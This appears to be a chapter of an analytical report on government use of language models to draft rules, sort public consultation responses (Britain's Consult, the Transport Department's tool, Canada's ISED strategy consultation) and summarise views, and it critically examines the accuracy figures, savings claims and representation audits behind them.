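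A similar test could measure how well a model finds errors. Researchers would plant known errors in bills and record how many the model found and how many false alarms it raised. Suppose a 100-page bill contains 20 errors. A model that finds 18 of them and raises 12 false alarms gives a lawyer 30 points to check, which is very useful. If it finds the same 18 but raises 600 false alarms, the lawyer may stop reading the flags and miss the real errors. The model misses two errors in either case, so the lawyer cannot assume the rest of the bill is free of errors.

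### Checking a draft

The basic check is to compare the draft with its instructions. A reviewer can number the instructions and mark each phrase of the draft with the number of the instruction that justifies it. In the voucher example, "within 24 hours" would have no number, so the reviewer would have to ask the minister about it or remove it. A model can do the first round of matching, but a person should make the final decision because the model may find a loose justification for nearly anything. For example, "a fair chance" could seem to support almost any deadline.

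The reviewer also needs to see the model's prompts. Ascher recommends giving them to officials along with the output, so that officials can spot any that pushed the model towards one conclusion. For example, someone reviewing SweetREX's recommendations would learn more from its nine criteria than from a column marked "NO".

Ascher also suggests putting the same question to a model several times, since chance affects the answers. In drafting, this is an easy way to find choices the instruction left open. If five drafts of the voucher clause allow 7, 14, 14, 30 and 60 days, the instruction did not settle the period. Agreement among the drafts is weaker evidence that it did. All five may say 14 days because that number is common in other laws, and the minister may still want 21.

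Ordinary software can do much of the citation and reference checking. It can look up every citation in an official database, which would catch an invented statute, and list every other provision that mentions a section the bill repeals. It can also confirm that a cited section exists, but it cannot easily tell whether that section is about the right subject. A person, or a model whose answer a person checks, has to read the cited text and decide whether it supports the claim.

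To test what a draft would do, a reviewer writes scenarios with specific facts and checks what result the draft gives in each and whether the minister wants that result. For example, one shop's delivery was due on 1 March and its licence is withdrawn on 22 March. Another has 199 square metres of sales floor and later expands to 210. A third has a supplier that fails every fortnight. Models are good at generating many such cases, including odd ones that a tired drafter would not think of. The minister, or someone who knows what the minister wants, must still decide the right answer to each.

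Some rules can also be written as executable code. For the voucher clause, the code would take the shop's floor area, stock, orders and deliveries, and today's date, and calculate whether the Department may withdraw the licence. Whoever writes the code must decide whether "until 21 days after" 1 March allows withdrawal on 22 March or only from 23 March, because the English wording is ambiguous. A computer can then run the code on thousands of cases and report contradictions or unexpected results.

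French researchers built Catala for this purpose, a programming language in which lawyers and programmers write the code alongside the legal text. When the researchers translated the French rules on family benefits into Catala, they found an error in the government's software. The method works best for taxes, benefits and deadlines, which are already close to calculations, but code cannot settle whether a landlord acted "reasonably". The translation can also be wrong. If one model writes both the clause and the code, it may repeat a misunderstanding in both, and the two will match even though neither follows the instruction.

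### Speed gained and review needed

DOGE estimated that its tool would cut the time lawyers spend on each section of regulation from 30 hours to 1.2. In HUD's copy of the presentation, drafting the proposal falls from 10 hours to 0.5, analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments from 10 to 0.2, and drafting the final rule from 10 to 0.5. FedScoop gives figures of roughly 36 hours without the tool and 2.4 with it for legal and policy staff together. Those fit the presentation's headline claim of a 93% saving, although FedScoop describes them as the time for reviewing comments alone.

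The starting figures are not credible for a large docket. For a rule with one section, 10 hours for 100,000 comments allows about a third of a second per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the assumptions were "wildly incorrect" and that this work often took weeks, even on rules the department wanted to issue quickly. A veteran of the CFPB's regulations office, writing in Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, was also startled by the numbers. If the old process takes longer than DOGE assumed, a working tool would save more hours than promised. But DOGE's estimate of the existing work is so far off that its estimate of the work with AI is unreliable too.

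By these figures, a lawyer using the tool has little time for review. At half an hour per section, the lawyer would spend five hours on the proposal for a ten-section rule. At two minutes a page, that is time to read 150 pages once, without looking up any citations.

A model saves time only if generating and checking its draft takes less time than writing one by hand. Suppose a lawyer needs 30 hours to write a section and its explanation, and a model needs 20 minutes. If the lawyer then spends 6 hours on citations, 4 on comparing the draft with its instructions, and 5 on test cases and corrections, the job takes a little over 15 hours, about half as long. If the lawyer has to repeat the research to find out what the draft left out, most of the saving disappears.

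Ascher argues that agencies should not use a model where checking its answer would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision by reading it, but checking a model's claim that the rule fits every relevant decision means redoing the research. How hard it is to check SweetREX's answer about statutory requirements depends on the answer. A "yes" that quotes the relevant statute is quick to verify, but a "no" means that nothing in the statutes requires the section, so someone has to read all of them to check it.

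Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, goes further on behalf of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Skerry argues that checking a record built by AI and finding what is missing would probably take longer than having experts build it. That is plausible for scientific evidence on a new hazard, but much less so for renumbering a regulation or converting an approved list of changes into legal form, where software can check most of the result. Skerry also argues that value judgments in rule-writing, such as how much clean air is worth, should be made by people who are accountable for them. A more accurate model would not meet that objection, but a process that brought each such judgment to an official would largely meet it.

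Faster drafting also shortens only part of the process. The staple-food rule was open for comment for two months, which AI can't shorten. Before publication, offices within an agency have to agree on a policy and the White House has to review it. An agency that produces ten times as many drafts will need more of its experts' time at each of these stages, unless they check each draft less. Ascher therefore thinks agencies should generate only as much text as their staff can review, whereas Zerzan's "flooding the zone" would let output exceed that capacity. An agency that issues badly checked rules may also lose the time it saved, since *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

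Drafting also helps officials discover what they have not decided. "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," says Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law quoted by Ascher. A minister writing the voucher clause by hand would have run into the question of the deadline. A drafting tool could preserve that benefit by listing the open questions before it writes and leaving a visible blank for each one that nobody has answered. This would take longer than 20 minutes, mostly because officials would need time to decide.

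## How do governments use AI to read public comments?

Agencies that draft rules with AI may also use it to read public comments on those rules. Britain has published the most detailed evidence on how well this works. Its government runs 500 to 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials or contractors have read the responses and counted the points people made. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built a tool called Consult to do much of this work and has tested it on live consultations. American agencies use similar tools, but most public information about them comes from short official descriptions.

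### How Consult works

Consult analyses the answers to one consultation question at a time. DSIT's *Consult*, a record that Britain's science and technology department published in May 2025, describes the steps. A language model, GPT-4o at the time, first receives background on the proposal so that it can interpret the question. It labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, batches the answers by label, and lists the themes in each batch. It then merges similar themes and rewords them in neutral terms. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

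Officials who know the policy review this list and can merge, split, rename, add or delete themes. Once they approve it, the model goes through the answers again and assigns each one to the themes it mentions, giving a reason. Staff can check these assignments against the original text and correct them by ticking boxes. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets staff read the answers assigned to it.

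The officials' edits matter because the list of themes determines what the government can count. In one consultation, the model put every legally protected characteristic, such as age and disability, into a single theme. Officials gave each characteristic its own theme. Without that change, the dashboard could not have shown how many people raised disability.

### The Scottish consultation

The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which asked how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. About 2,000 people and organisations responded to its six open questions. Four officials reviewed the themes, and six reviewers then checked how the model had assigned them to answers, with one reviewer for each answer. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewers left 60% of the assignments unchanged. The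 average F1 score was 0.76 out of 1.

An F1 score combines precision and recall, which DOCKETBench reported separately. Suppose a model decides that 90 responses mention cost, a person decides that 100 do, and they agree on 72. The model's precision is 72/90 = 0.80 and its recall is 72/100 = 0.72. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72) ≈ 0.76

The F1 score is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A model that assigned every theme to every response would have perfect recall but low precision, so its F1 would be poor.

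Makinson and colleagues calculated the score for each answer and then averaged the results, so a one-line answer counted as much as a long one. If the reviewer assigned themes A, B and C and Consult assigned only A and B, precision was 1, recall was 2/3 and F1 was 0.8.

A score of 0.76 means Consult and the reviewers often disagreed, but human reviewers also disagree with each other. In an earlier evaluation, two reviewers scored 0.81 when compared with each other and chose exactly the same themes for 62% of responses.

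The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* reported that Consult had produced "nearly identical results" to officials. That is a fair description of the theme rankings on most questions, but not of the themes assigned to individual responses. Makinson and colleagues argue that the rankings matter more, because policymakers mainly want to know which themes are most common. When reviewers corrected the assignments, themes moved by an average of about one place or less in the rankings.

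Even small changes in rank can matter, though. In the evaluation's example question, Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times. After reviewers corrected the results, A had 250 mentions and B had 329. Each theme moved only one place, but an official relying on Consult's counts would have misidentified the most common theme. On two other questions, one theme moved five places.

### Is Consult as accurate as people?

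The next, much larger test used responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed how England and Wales regulate their water companies and received over 50,000 responses in 2025. Consult scored 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* concluded that the tool was at least as accurate as humans. It also reported that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

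The last two percentages are not comparable. Incubator for AI's *Insights* explains that 83% is the share of responses for which at least one reviewer chose exactly the same themes as Consult. Consult had two chances to match a reviewer, while each reviewer could match only the other. The fairer figure is the 64% to 69% of Consult's answers that reviewers left unchanged.

Even that figure favours Consult, because the reviewers were correcting its suggestions instead of answering from scratch. People may accept a plausible answer already on the screen. The method would also favour Consult if the reviewers checked every answer carefully. Suppose two reviewers each change a third of its answers, independently. Each agrees with Consult on two-thirds of the answers, but both keep the same answer only 2/3 × 2/3 = 44% of the time. Unless reviewers often make the same corrections, they will agree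 with Consult more than with each other. This could be true even if every correction fixed a real mistake, as long as the reviewers caught different ones.

The same figures also provide some evidence in Consult's favour. Both reviewers accepted its answer for about half the responses (64 + 69 − 83 = 50). They agreed with each other on 55%, so they both made the same correction to Consult's answer for only about 5% of responses.

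The Department for Work and Pensions ran a third test on its consultation about disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people checked 87,738 answers. Consult scored 0.816 for agreement with a reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Its score was almost the same for respondents who reported a disability (0.819) and those who did not (0.815).

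However, comparing Consult's score with the two reviewers' score would be misleading, because the reviewers' score came from the first phase of the test and Consult's came from the second. Between the phases, policy experts gave more feedback on the themes. On a separate set of answers, collected by an online campaign, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers in the first phase, when the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86. The evaluation described this as encouraging, but such a large rise suggests that the themes or the way people reviewed them had changed.

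Britain's Department for Transport avoided some of these problems when it tested its own tool, which uses Google's Gemini models. In the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), people first labelled about 9,100 responses without seeing the tool's answers. The tool scored 0.75 against their labels. It found 90% of the themes people had assigned, but also assigned many they had not. In live use, where people corrected the tool's answers, it scored 0.93.

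| Test | Did people see the AI's answer first? | F1, AI and people | F1, people and each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, water | Yes | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Transport tool, earlier surveys | No | 0.75 | Measured in other ways |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | Not measured |

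Seeing the AI's answer probably doesn't account for the whole rise from 0.75 to 0.93, because the live test also covered different questions and only 720 responses. But the gap is large enough that a score from people who correct a tool's answers should not count as evidence that they would have reached the same answers alone.

An early test of Consult also had people label responses. According to DSIT, Consult chose the same themes as a senior adviser 62% of the time, while two other advisers did so 70% to 73% of the time. Those two agreed with each other 62% of the time. The Transport Department found that its tool generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. These results suggest that models can assign themes roughly as consistently as trained staff, but they don't establish that the models are more accurate.

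### Themes that nobody proposed

All these scores measure how well a model assigns comments to a list of themes, so a good score does not mean the list is complete. In the American staple-food rulemaking, two comments about butter changed the rule. If the list had contained "dairy" but not "butter", a model and a reviewer could both have assigned those comments to "dairy", giving the model a perfect score of 1.

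The Scottish reviewers could mark an answer "Other" if it gave a reason that was not on the list. They did so 793 times, while Consult did so only 47 times. Some of the reviewers' marks were mistakes, and some recorded that an answer was negative, but Consult still rarely flagged missing themes. Officials later found most of the missing themes in a longer list that the model had produced before it merged themes. They concluded that they should have trusted its first suggestions more, so officials started from the long list for the benefits consultation.

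Reviewers of the benefits consultation chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of answers in the main phase. The Incubator for AI reasonably took this as reassurance that the list was not missing a common theme, but nearly 3,200 of the 70,738 answers still made a point outside the list. The evaluation also left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers when it compared rankings. This makes sense for measuring changes in the order of common themes, but it would exclude points as rare as those in the two butter comments, which were less than 1% of their docket.

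The Transport Department's tool looks for common themes and also for rare points, which it labels "golden insights". Officials also read a random sample of responses to find themes the tool missed. In the tests where people had worked independently, the tool found 124 of their 165 main themes, or 75%. The share ranged from 57% to 85% on individual questions. Half of the themes the tool proposed matched none of theirs. Some of those may have been real themes that people had overlooked, and others may have been too minor or wrong.

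A random sample is good for finding common themes but unreliable for finding rare ones. Someone who read a random 100 of the 231 staple-food comments would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing both comments on butter.

Mistakes in the list of themes also carry over into the assignments. The 0.75 in the Department for Transport's test came from a model using themes that people had written. In an earlier experiment the department cites, models had to use their own themes while people used theirs. The best F1 was 0.45, because a model cannot assign a response to a theme it has missed. Officials' time is therefore probably better spent on the list than on correcting individual assignments, though working on the list can't recover a point that neither they nor the model noticed.

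### Savings claimed and savings measured

Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, roughly half a penny each. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. They cannot have read everything carefully in that time. The Scottish reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check an answer, and at that speed checking 50,000 would take about 320 hours. Most of the saving therefore came from not having people read every response.

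This was less risky than it sounds, because the Commission did not rely on Consult alone. According to its summary of responses (Independent Water Commission, 2025), policy experts analysed each long submission from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. About 96% of the 50,114 responses came through four organised campaigns. Two of these campaigns, with 4,146 responses, did not follow the Commission's questionnaire, so it considered them separately. Consult may therefore have sorted somewhat fewer than 50,000 responses for the main analysis.

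The government has claimed that Consult could save much more, sparing officials 75,000 days of analysis a year, worth £20 million. But that is the estimated amount it now spends on this work, according to Incubator for AI's *Consult*, so the tool would have to eliminate the work entirely to save that much. People still have to approve themes, check results and write the government's response. When the science department used the software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, staff found the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write the report.

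The claim that Consult is 400 times cheaper than existing methods comes from its early test. Consult labelled the sample in 3 minutes, compared with 6 hours for people, but the 3 minutes did not include checking its answers. If each adviser spent 6 hours on 600 responses, they took 36 seconds per response. The Scottish reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check one, only about a third less. The comparison is rough because the consultations were different, but it suggests that officials who check every answer will save far less than the claim implies.

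Consult also made no procedural errors in the early test, while people made them on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping one or putting a label in the wrong place. Scottish officials said the tool gave them more time to think about what the responses meant for policy. But they found approving the themes demanding and slow, and the evaluators concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations.

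The Transport Department estimates that its tool saved £500,000 and 15,000 hours on four projects with 200,000 responses. It compared the tool's cost with the cost of having people analyse every response rigorously, but it notes that the government analyses only a sample of responses to some large consultations. In those cases, part of the estimated saving is for work that nobody would have done, and the real benefit is a more complete analysis. The department's forecast savings of £1.5 million to £4 million a year also rely on rough estimates, including a cost of £80,000 to £100,000 for a medium-sized consultation.

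The Scottish and benefits evaluations timed people checking Consult's work, but did not time a similar team working without it. A better test would give the same consultation to two teams, one with the tool and one without, and record how many hours each took to finish its report. It would also have to compare the reports, since a team could save time by missing things.

### From pilot to general use

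Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments during its pilot, saving tens of thousands of hours and millions of pounds, according to the Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. Demand exceeds capacity, and departments have had to join a waiting list since July 2026, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026). The Incubator was not accepting new consultations while it tested the tool on a small number of live ones.

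As more departments use Consult, officials will probably check a smaller share of its answers. Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every response, but only once they had more confidence in the assignments. The government said in May 2025 that it would soon use the tool on major consultations without officials reviewing each response. In discussions with 144 members of the public, the Incubator found strong support for Consult, partly because people oversaw its work. That support might weaken if participants learned that no official would read most responses.

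It is also unclear how much officials must read under British law. DSIT acknowledged legal concerns about how to use AI while ensuring that officials read and consider all responses appropriately. A department could argue that it has considered a response if a model assigned it to a theme and a minister read about that theme. The argument is more convincing for the thousandth copy of a campaign letter than for a response with evidence that nobody else supplied.

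### Tools in American agencies

Other governments also use models to analyse consultations, as Canada did for its national AI strategy. In the United States, a federal law requires agencies to list their uses of AI every year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Super Intelligence*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule, Lee reports. The Department of Transportation uses an AI agent, a system that can carry out several steps by itself, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

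Labelling comments as support or opposition has limited use for American agencies, because comments are not votes. Someone could support the staple-food rule but object to counting butter as a staple, and officials who read only the comments labelled "oppose" would miss that objection. The labels can also be wrong. In Consult's early test, the model agreed with the senior adviser about stance roughly 85% of the time, about as often as the other advisers did. At that rate, a senior official might dispute about 1,500 labels in a docket of 10,000 comments.

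The public can learn from a short description that an agency uses a tool, but not how often the tool makes mistakes or whether a person will also read the comments. Outsiders can find the flaws in the British evaluations because the government published its methods and scores. It has also released Consult's code, so other researchers can test the software on their own sets of comments.

Former officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules because of how agencies used AI. Agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, said it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. This would be a serious problem if an agency gave a model's conclusion as its reason for a rule. It would matter less if the model only sorted the comments, because officials could still give their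 own reasons, and a court could compare those reasons with the docket.

The greater legal risk with sorting is that a model puts a significant comment in the wrong group, so nobody reads it and the agency fails to answer it. Staff could reduce this risk by reading every long or technical submission, as the Water Commission's experts did. They would still need a way to find important short comments, such as two lines from a shopkeeper about a problem that the trade associations missed.

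## Do AI summaries leave out some views?

After a model has sorted the comments, someone usually summarizes them, and ministers and reporters tend to read the summary instead of the comments. A few sentences can't include everything that thousands of people wrote, but whether they omit some kinds of views more than others matters, because someone who reads only the summary can't tell what is missing. Canada's government published both a summary and the answers behind it, so outsiders could compare them.

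### Canada's AI strategy consultation

In October 2025 Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, asked the public 26 questions about the country's next AI strategy. More than 11,300 participants sent over 64,600 answers. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), four language models, including one from the Canadian company Cohere, helped sort the answers into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and required the system to categorise at least 90% of answers successfully. The report paraphrases some of the models' text and copies some of it directly. ISED called the result "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

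The report covers each of eight topics in a few paragraphs, without giving the number of people who held any view. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, tried to measure this by counting keywords. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* found words about AI's economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and words about its harms in 34.6%. This measure is rough, because someone who writes "ethical" is not necessarily worried, and ISED itself asked respondents how to keep research "ethically grounded". BetaKit also asked the minister's office how ISED had weighted the responses. A spokesperson pointed to the published report and data but did not answer the question.

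### How the audit worked

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, checked ISED's six-sentence summaries of two topics, "education and skills" and "safe AI and public trust". Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic into one response and removed those that were in French, off topic or under five words. This left 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust. Most of these respondents had answered on both topics.

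The audit relied on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Software can compare two embeddings by calculating their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A response's coverage score is its similarity to the closest sentence in the summary:

c(i) = maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of response i, and sⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j. If a response about privacy scores 0.6 against the sentence on bias and privacy breaches, and at most 0.4 against the other five, its coverage score is 0.6.

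The average score was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. Mahajan classified people as "excluded" if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average, which meant below 0.39 for education and 0.42 for trust. This applied to 16.9% of the education responses and 15.3% of the trust responses.

Mahajan also compared the official summaries with random ones. A program drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary and recalculated everyone's coverage, repeating this 2,000 times. The random summaries averaged 0.565 for education and 0.579 for trust. The official ones scored 9.1% and 8.0% lower.

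### Was the official summary worse than a random one?

Probably not. The randomly drawn texts were whole responses, with answers to up to three questions, while the official summary had only single sentences. Longer texts contain more for other people's responses to match. People who answer the same question also tend to write alike, while officials write more formally. A formal summary that included every view could therefore score lower than six informal responses that included only a few.

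In a later abstract of the same paper, Mahajan compared the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length. This time the official summaries had higher average coverage, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The first version's main finding, that ISED's summaries did worse than chance, should therefore be dropped.

The totals for excluded people are not very informative either. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values are more than one standard deviation below the average, and the audit's figures are close to that. The cut-off also moves with the scores. If ISED had rewritten a summary so that every response scored 0.2 higher, the same people would still have counted as excluded.

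In a bell curve, 2.3% of responses would fall below a stricter cut-off, two standard deviations under the average. The audit found 1.6% for education but 4.6% for trust, so the trust summary represented an unusually large share of people much worse than average.

The first version also reported that more than 86% of the concepts in the education responses were missing from the summary, and called this "inconsistent with good-faith compression". But the software had extracted 2,272 key phrases from the responses and only 30 from the summary, and almost any six-sentence text would miss most of the phrases in the responses.

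### Which responses scored low

Differences between groups of responses are better evidence. Software grouped responses with similar embeddings, forming nine groups for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o mini read the ten responses nearest each group's centre and then named the group. The table shows the groups with the highest exclusion rates and some of those with the lowest.

| Topic | Group of responses | Responses | Average coverage | Excluded |
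|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 0.325 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 0.401 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 0.422 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.576 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.705 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 0.309 | 88.1% |
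| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 0.414 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 0.447 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Trust through education and regulation | 584 | 0.556 | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.648 | 0.0% |

On each topic, three groups account for about 95% of the excluded responses. The groups ranked in the same order when Mahajan changed the cut-off, and the same groups were at a disadvantage with two other embedding models. The later abstract also reports that low scores were concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and oversight.

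For these two groups, anyone can check the result by reading the summaries. According to Mahajan, the critics of educational technology objected to the exploitation of data and to companies' influence over teaching. ISED's education summary mentions neither objection, though it lists concerns about jobs, the environment and "cognitive dependency". The trust summary describes what would make AI trustworthy, such as audits, certification and oversight bodies. It leaves out the view of the 193 people in the "distrust" group, 7% of the total, who doubted that technology companies could be held to account at all. One sentence would have been enough to tell ministers about them. The report's conclusion describes a "general consensus among participants" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance.

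Still, the audit does not show that ISED's report left out critics in general. Only 0.7% of the responses in the group sceptical of AI in education counted as excluded. Subtracting the other groups from the total shows that the same was true of at most about 3% of the 415 responses in the group that doubted AI could be trusted. This fits the trust summary, which mentions "strong skepticism toward generative AI". It is harder to explain why half of the "transparency and regulation" group counted as excluded, since the summary's first sentence is about transparency and governance. The label came from ten of the 251 responses, so it may describe the group badly, or these people may have written in a way that lowers the score. Someone would have to read the responses to find out.

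### What the score can miss

Mahajan acknowledges that a low score can result from a fair generalisation. If a response warns that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the two texts are only moderately similar, but the summary has not left the response out. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a response was excluded.

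A high score can be misleading too. Texts about the same subject have similar embeddings even when they disagree, so a response opposing AI in schools could score well against ISED's sentence about adding AI education to the curriculum. That might be why the sceptics' coverage looks so good. The score also uses only the closest sentence in the summary. If someone made three points and the summary included only the least important, they could still count as well covered.

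The way people wrote also affected their scores. After adjusting for other features of the text, Mahajan found that the shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than the rest, and responses in assertive language scored about 0.02 higher. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 counted as excluded on both, when about 54 would be expected if the two results were unrelated. These people may have written in a style that scores badly, or held the same unpopular view on both topics.

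The audit is also much less reliable about individuals than about groups. When Mahajan used a different embedding model, 9% to 14% of people switched between excluded and included. Since only about 16% were originally excluded, another model would count as included roughly 30% to 45% of the people the first counted as excluded. An agency should not use such a score to tell someone that it had overlooked their comment.

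### Was AI responsible?

Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way language models summarise, but the audit examined only the final text, which people had reviewed and edited. A model may have left out the distrust of oversight, or an official may have deleted it. ISED has released the public's answers and its own report, but researchers would also need the models' drafts to tell which happened. To find out whether AI did worse than people, they would need a summary of the same length that officials wrote without AI.

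The audit also scored only 12 sentences of a longer report. Elsewhere, the report states that "stakeholders were divided" about AI and that critics warned of ethical, environmental and social harms. Its section on helping Canadian companies grow mentions fears of an AI bubble. A minister who read the whole report would have known that many people had doubts, but not how many people or exactly what their doubts were.

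ISED used the same method to summarize 32 papers by an expert task force, and critics again thought it had played down disagreements. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) points out that some experts wanted regulation soon, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. ISED's summary reports "widespread support" for safeguards and streamlined regulation and does not mention the dispute. Geist relied on summaries from ChatGPT and Perplexity, so this comparison could contain the same kind of error. But the papers are public, and there are few enough that someone could check the comparison by reading them all.

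Governments wrote bland summaries long before language models existed, and a department has its own reasons to say the public agrees with its plans. ISED does not appear to have replied to the audit.

### Minority opinions in an experiment

In an experiment, researchers can examine a model's summaries before anyone edits them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings from 7,500 Americans. Three thousand people wrote opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs and tipping. Five models then summarised batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and read a summary. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary represented their opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it seemed for making policy.

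The researchers wanted software that could predict these ratings, so that they could test more models without recruiting more people. General-purpose models predicted the ratings poorly. Their correlation with the human ratings (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relationship) never exceeded 0.4 on any measure, and the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human evaluations. Its correlation on the other 900 was about 0.48.

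That is better but still moderate. Some of the disagreement may come from the human raters. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so we can't tell how closely two people would have agreed. Still, an agency should not rely on a general-purpose chatbot to test whether a summary represents the public.

DeliberationJudge scored summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. Scores rose as models were given more opinions to summarize, then levelled off at about 100 opinions.

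To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented participants who answered "yes" less well than it represented the other participants. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

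A gap of 0.08 corresponds to about two-thirds of a point on the original five-point scale, because the researchers converted the ratings to values between 0.25 and 0.75 on a 0-to-1 scale.

People can be wrong about whether they are in the minority. One participant who claimed to be had written that more data was needed to judge tariffs, as many others had. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. The two methods identified almost entirely different people, but both showed a gap. Groups chosen at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

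DeliberationJudge produced all these minority scores, and it may be poor at detecting unusual opinions in a summary. That would create a gap even if the summary included those opinions, and the comparison with random groups does not rule out this explanation. People's own ratings of whether a summary included their view would be better evidence.

A short summary of 1,000 opinions about AI can also reasonably leave out the person who uses it to brew kombucha. But in rulemaking, a rare comment can matter more than a common one, as the two comments about butter did.

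### Omission and false attribution in parliament

A summary can also include a speaker but misreport what they said. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured this separately from omission. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then extracted everything that each summary attributed to each speaker, and software compared this with the original speech. Low recall meant that the summary left out much of the speech, and low precision meant that much of what it attributed to the speaker had no support in the speech.

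Standard measures of summary quality are poor at detecting these errors. In the researchers' toy example, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. A standard measure scored a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions at 0.72, and a fair paraphrase at only 0.62. Comparing the texts speaker by speaker lowered the swapped version's score to 0.50 and the paraphrase's to 0.56.

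When the models summarised a debate in one step, most of them represented some speakers better than others depending on when they spoke. The two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, represented the last speakers best and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 represented speakers most evenly across the debate.

Speakers of less widely used languages also fared worse, even when the models worked from official English translations. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because the software compared English text with speeches in their original languages and probably handles some of those languages badly.

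Most models also represented left-of-centre parties more fully. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning the models left out more of what other parties' members had said but did not invent more. The researchers adjusted for speaking order but not for how long or how concretely each member spoke, so the members' politics may not be the cause.

Consultation summaries rarely name individuals, but they can still misattribute views by presenting one group's view as everyone's. ISED's education summary begins "The respondents had a clear view", followed by a call for broad digital literacy and advanced AI expertise. Yet about 15% of the responses Mahajan analysed on that topic belonged to the group labelled "opposition to AI in society". Writing "many respondents" instead of "the respondents" would have avoided the problem without lengthening the summary.

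### Which remedies work?

Cunningham and colleagues told the models to "give equal attention to all speakers", but this did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order in any of them, and GPT-5's summaries became less accurate.

Summarising in stages made the treatment of early, middle and late speakers more even in all five models. Each model first filled in a form for every speech, recording its issue, position, arguments, proposals and a few quotations. It then summarised each part of the form across all the speeches and wrote the final summary from those summaries.

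However, some speakers' scores fell. For Claude Sonnet 4, the paper's regression implies that the first speaker's score fell from 0.46 to 0.38, while the score of someone speaking halfway through a debate rose from about 0.17 to 0.26. That is a reasonable trade if the aim is equal treatment, but the summaries still conveyed only a small part of what most people said, and the gaps between languages and parties remained.

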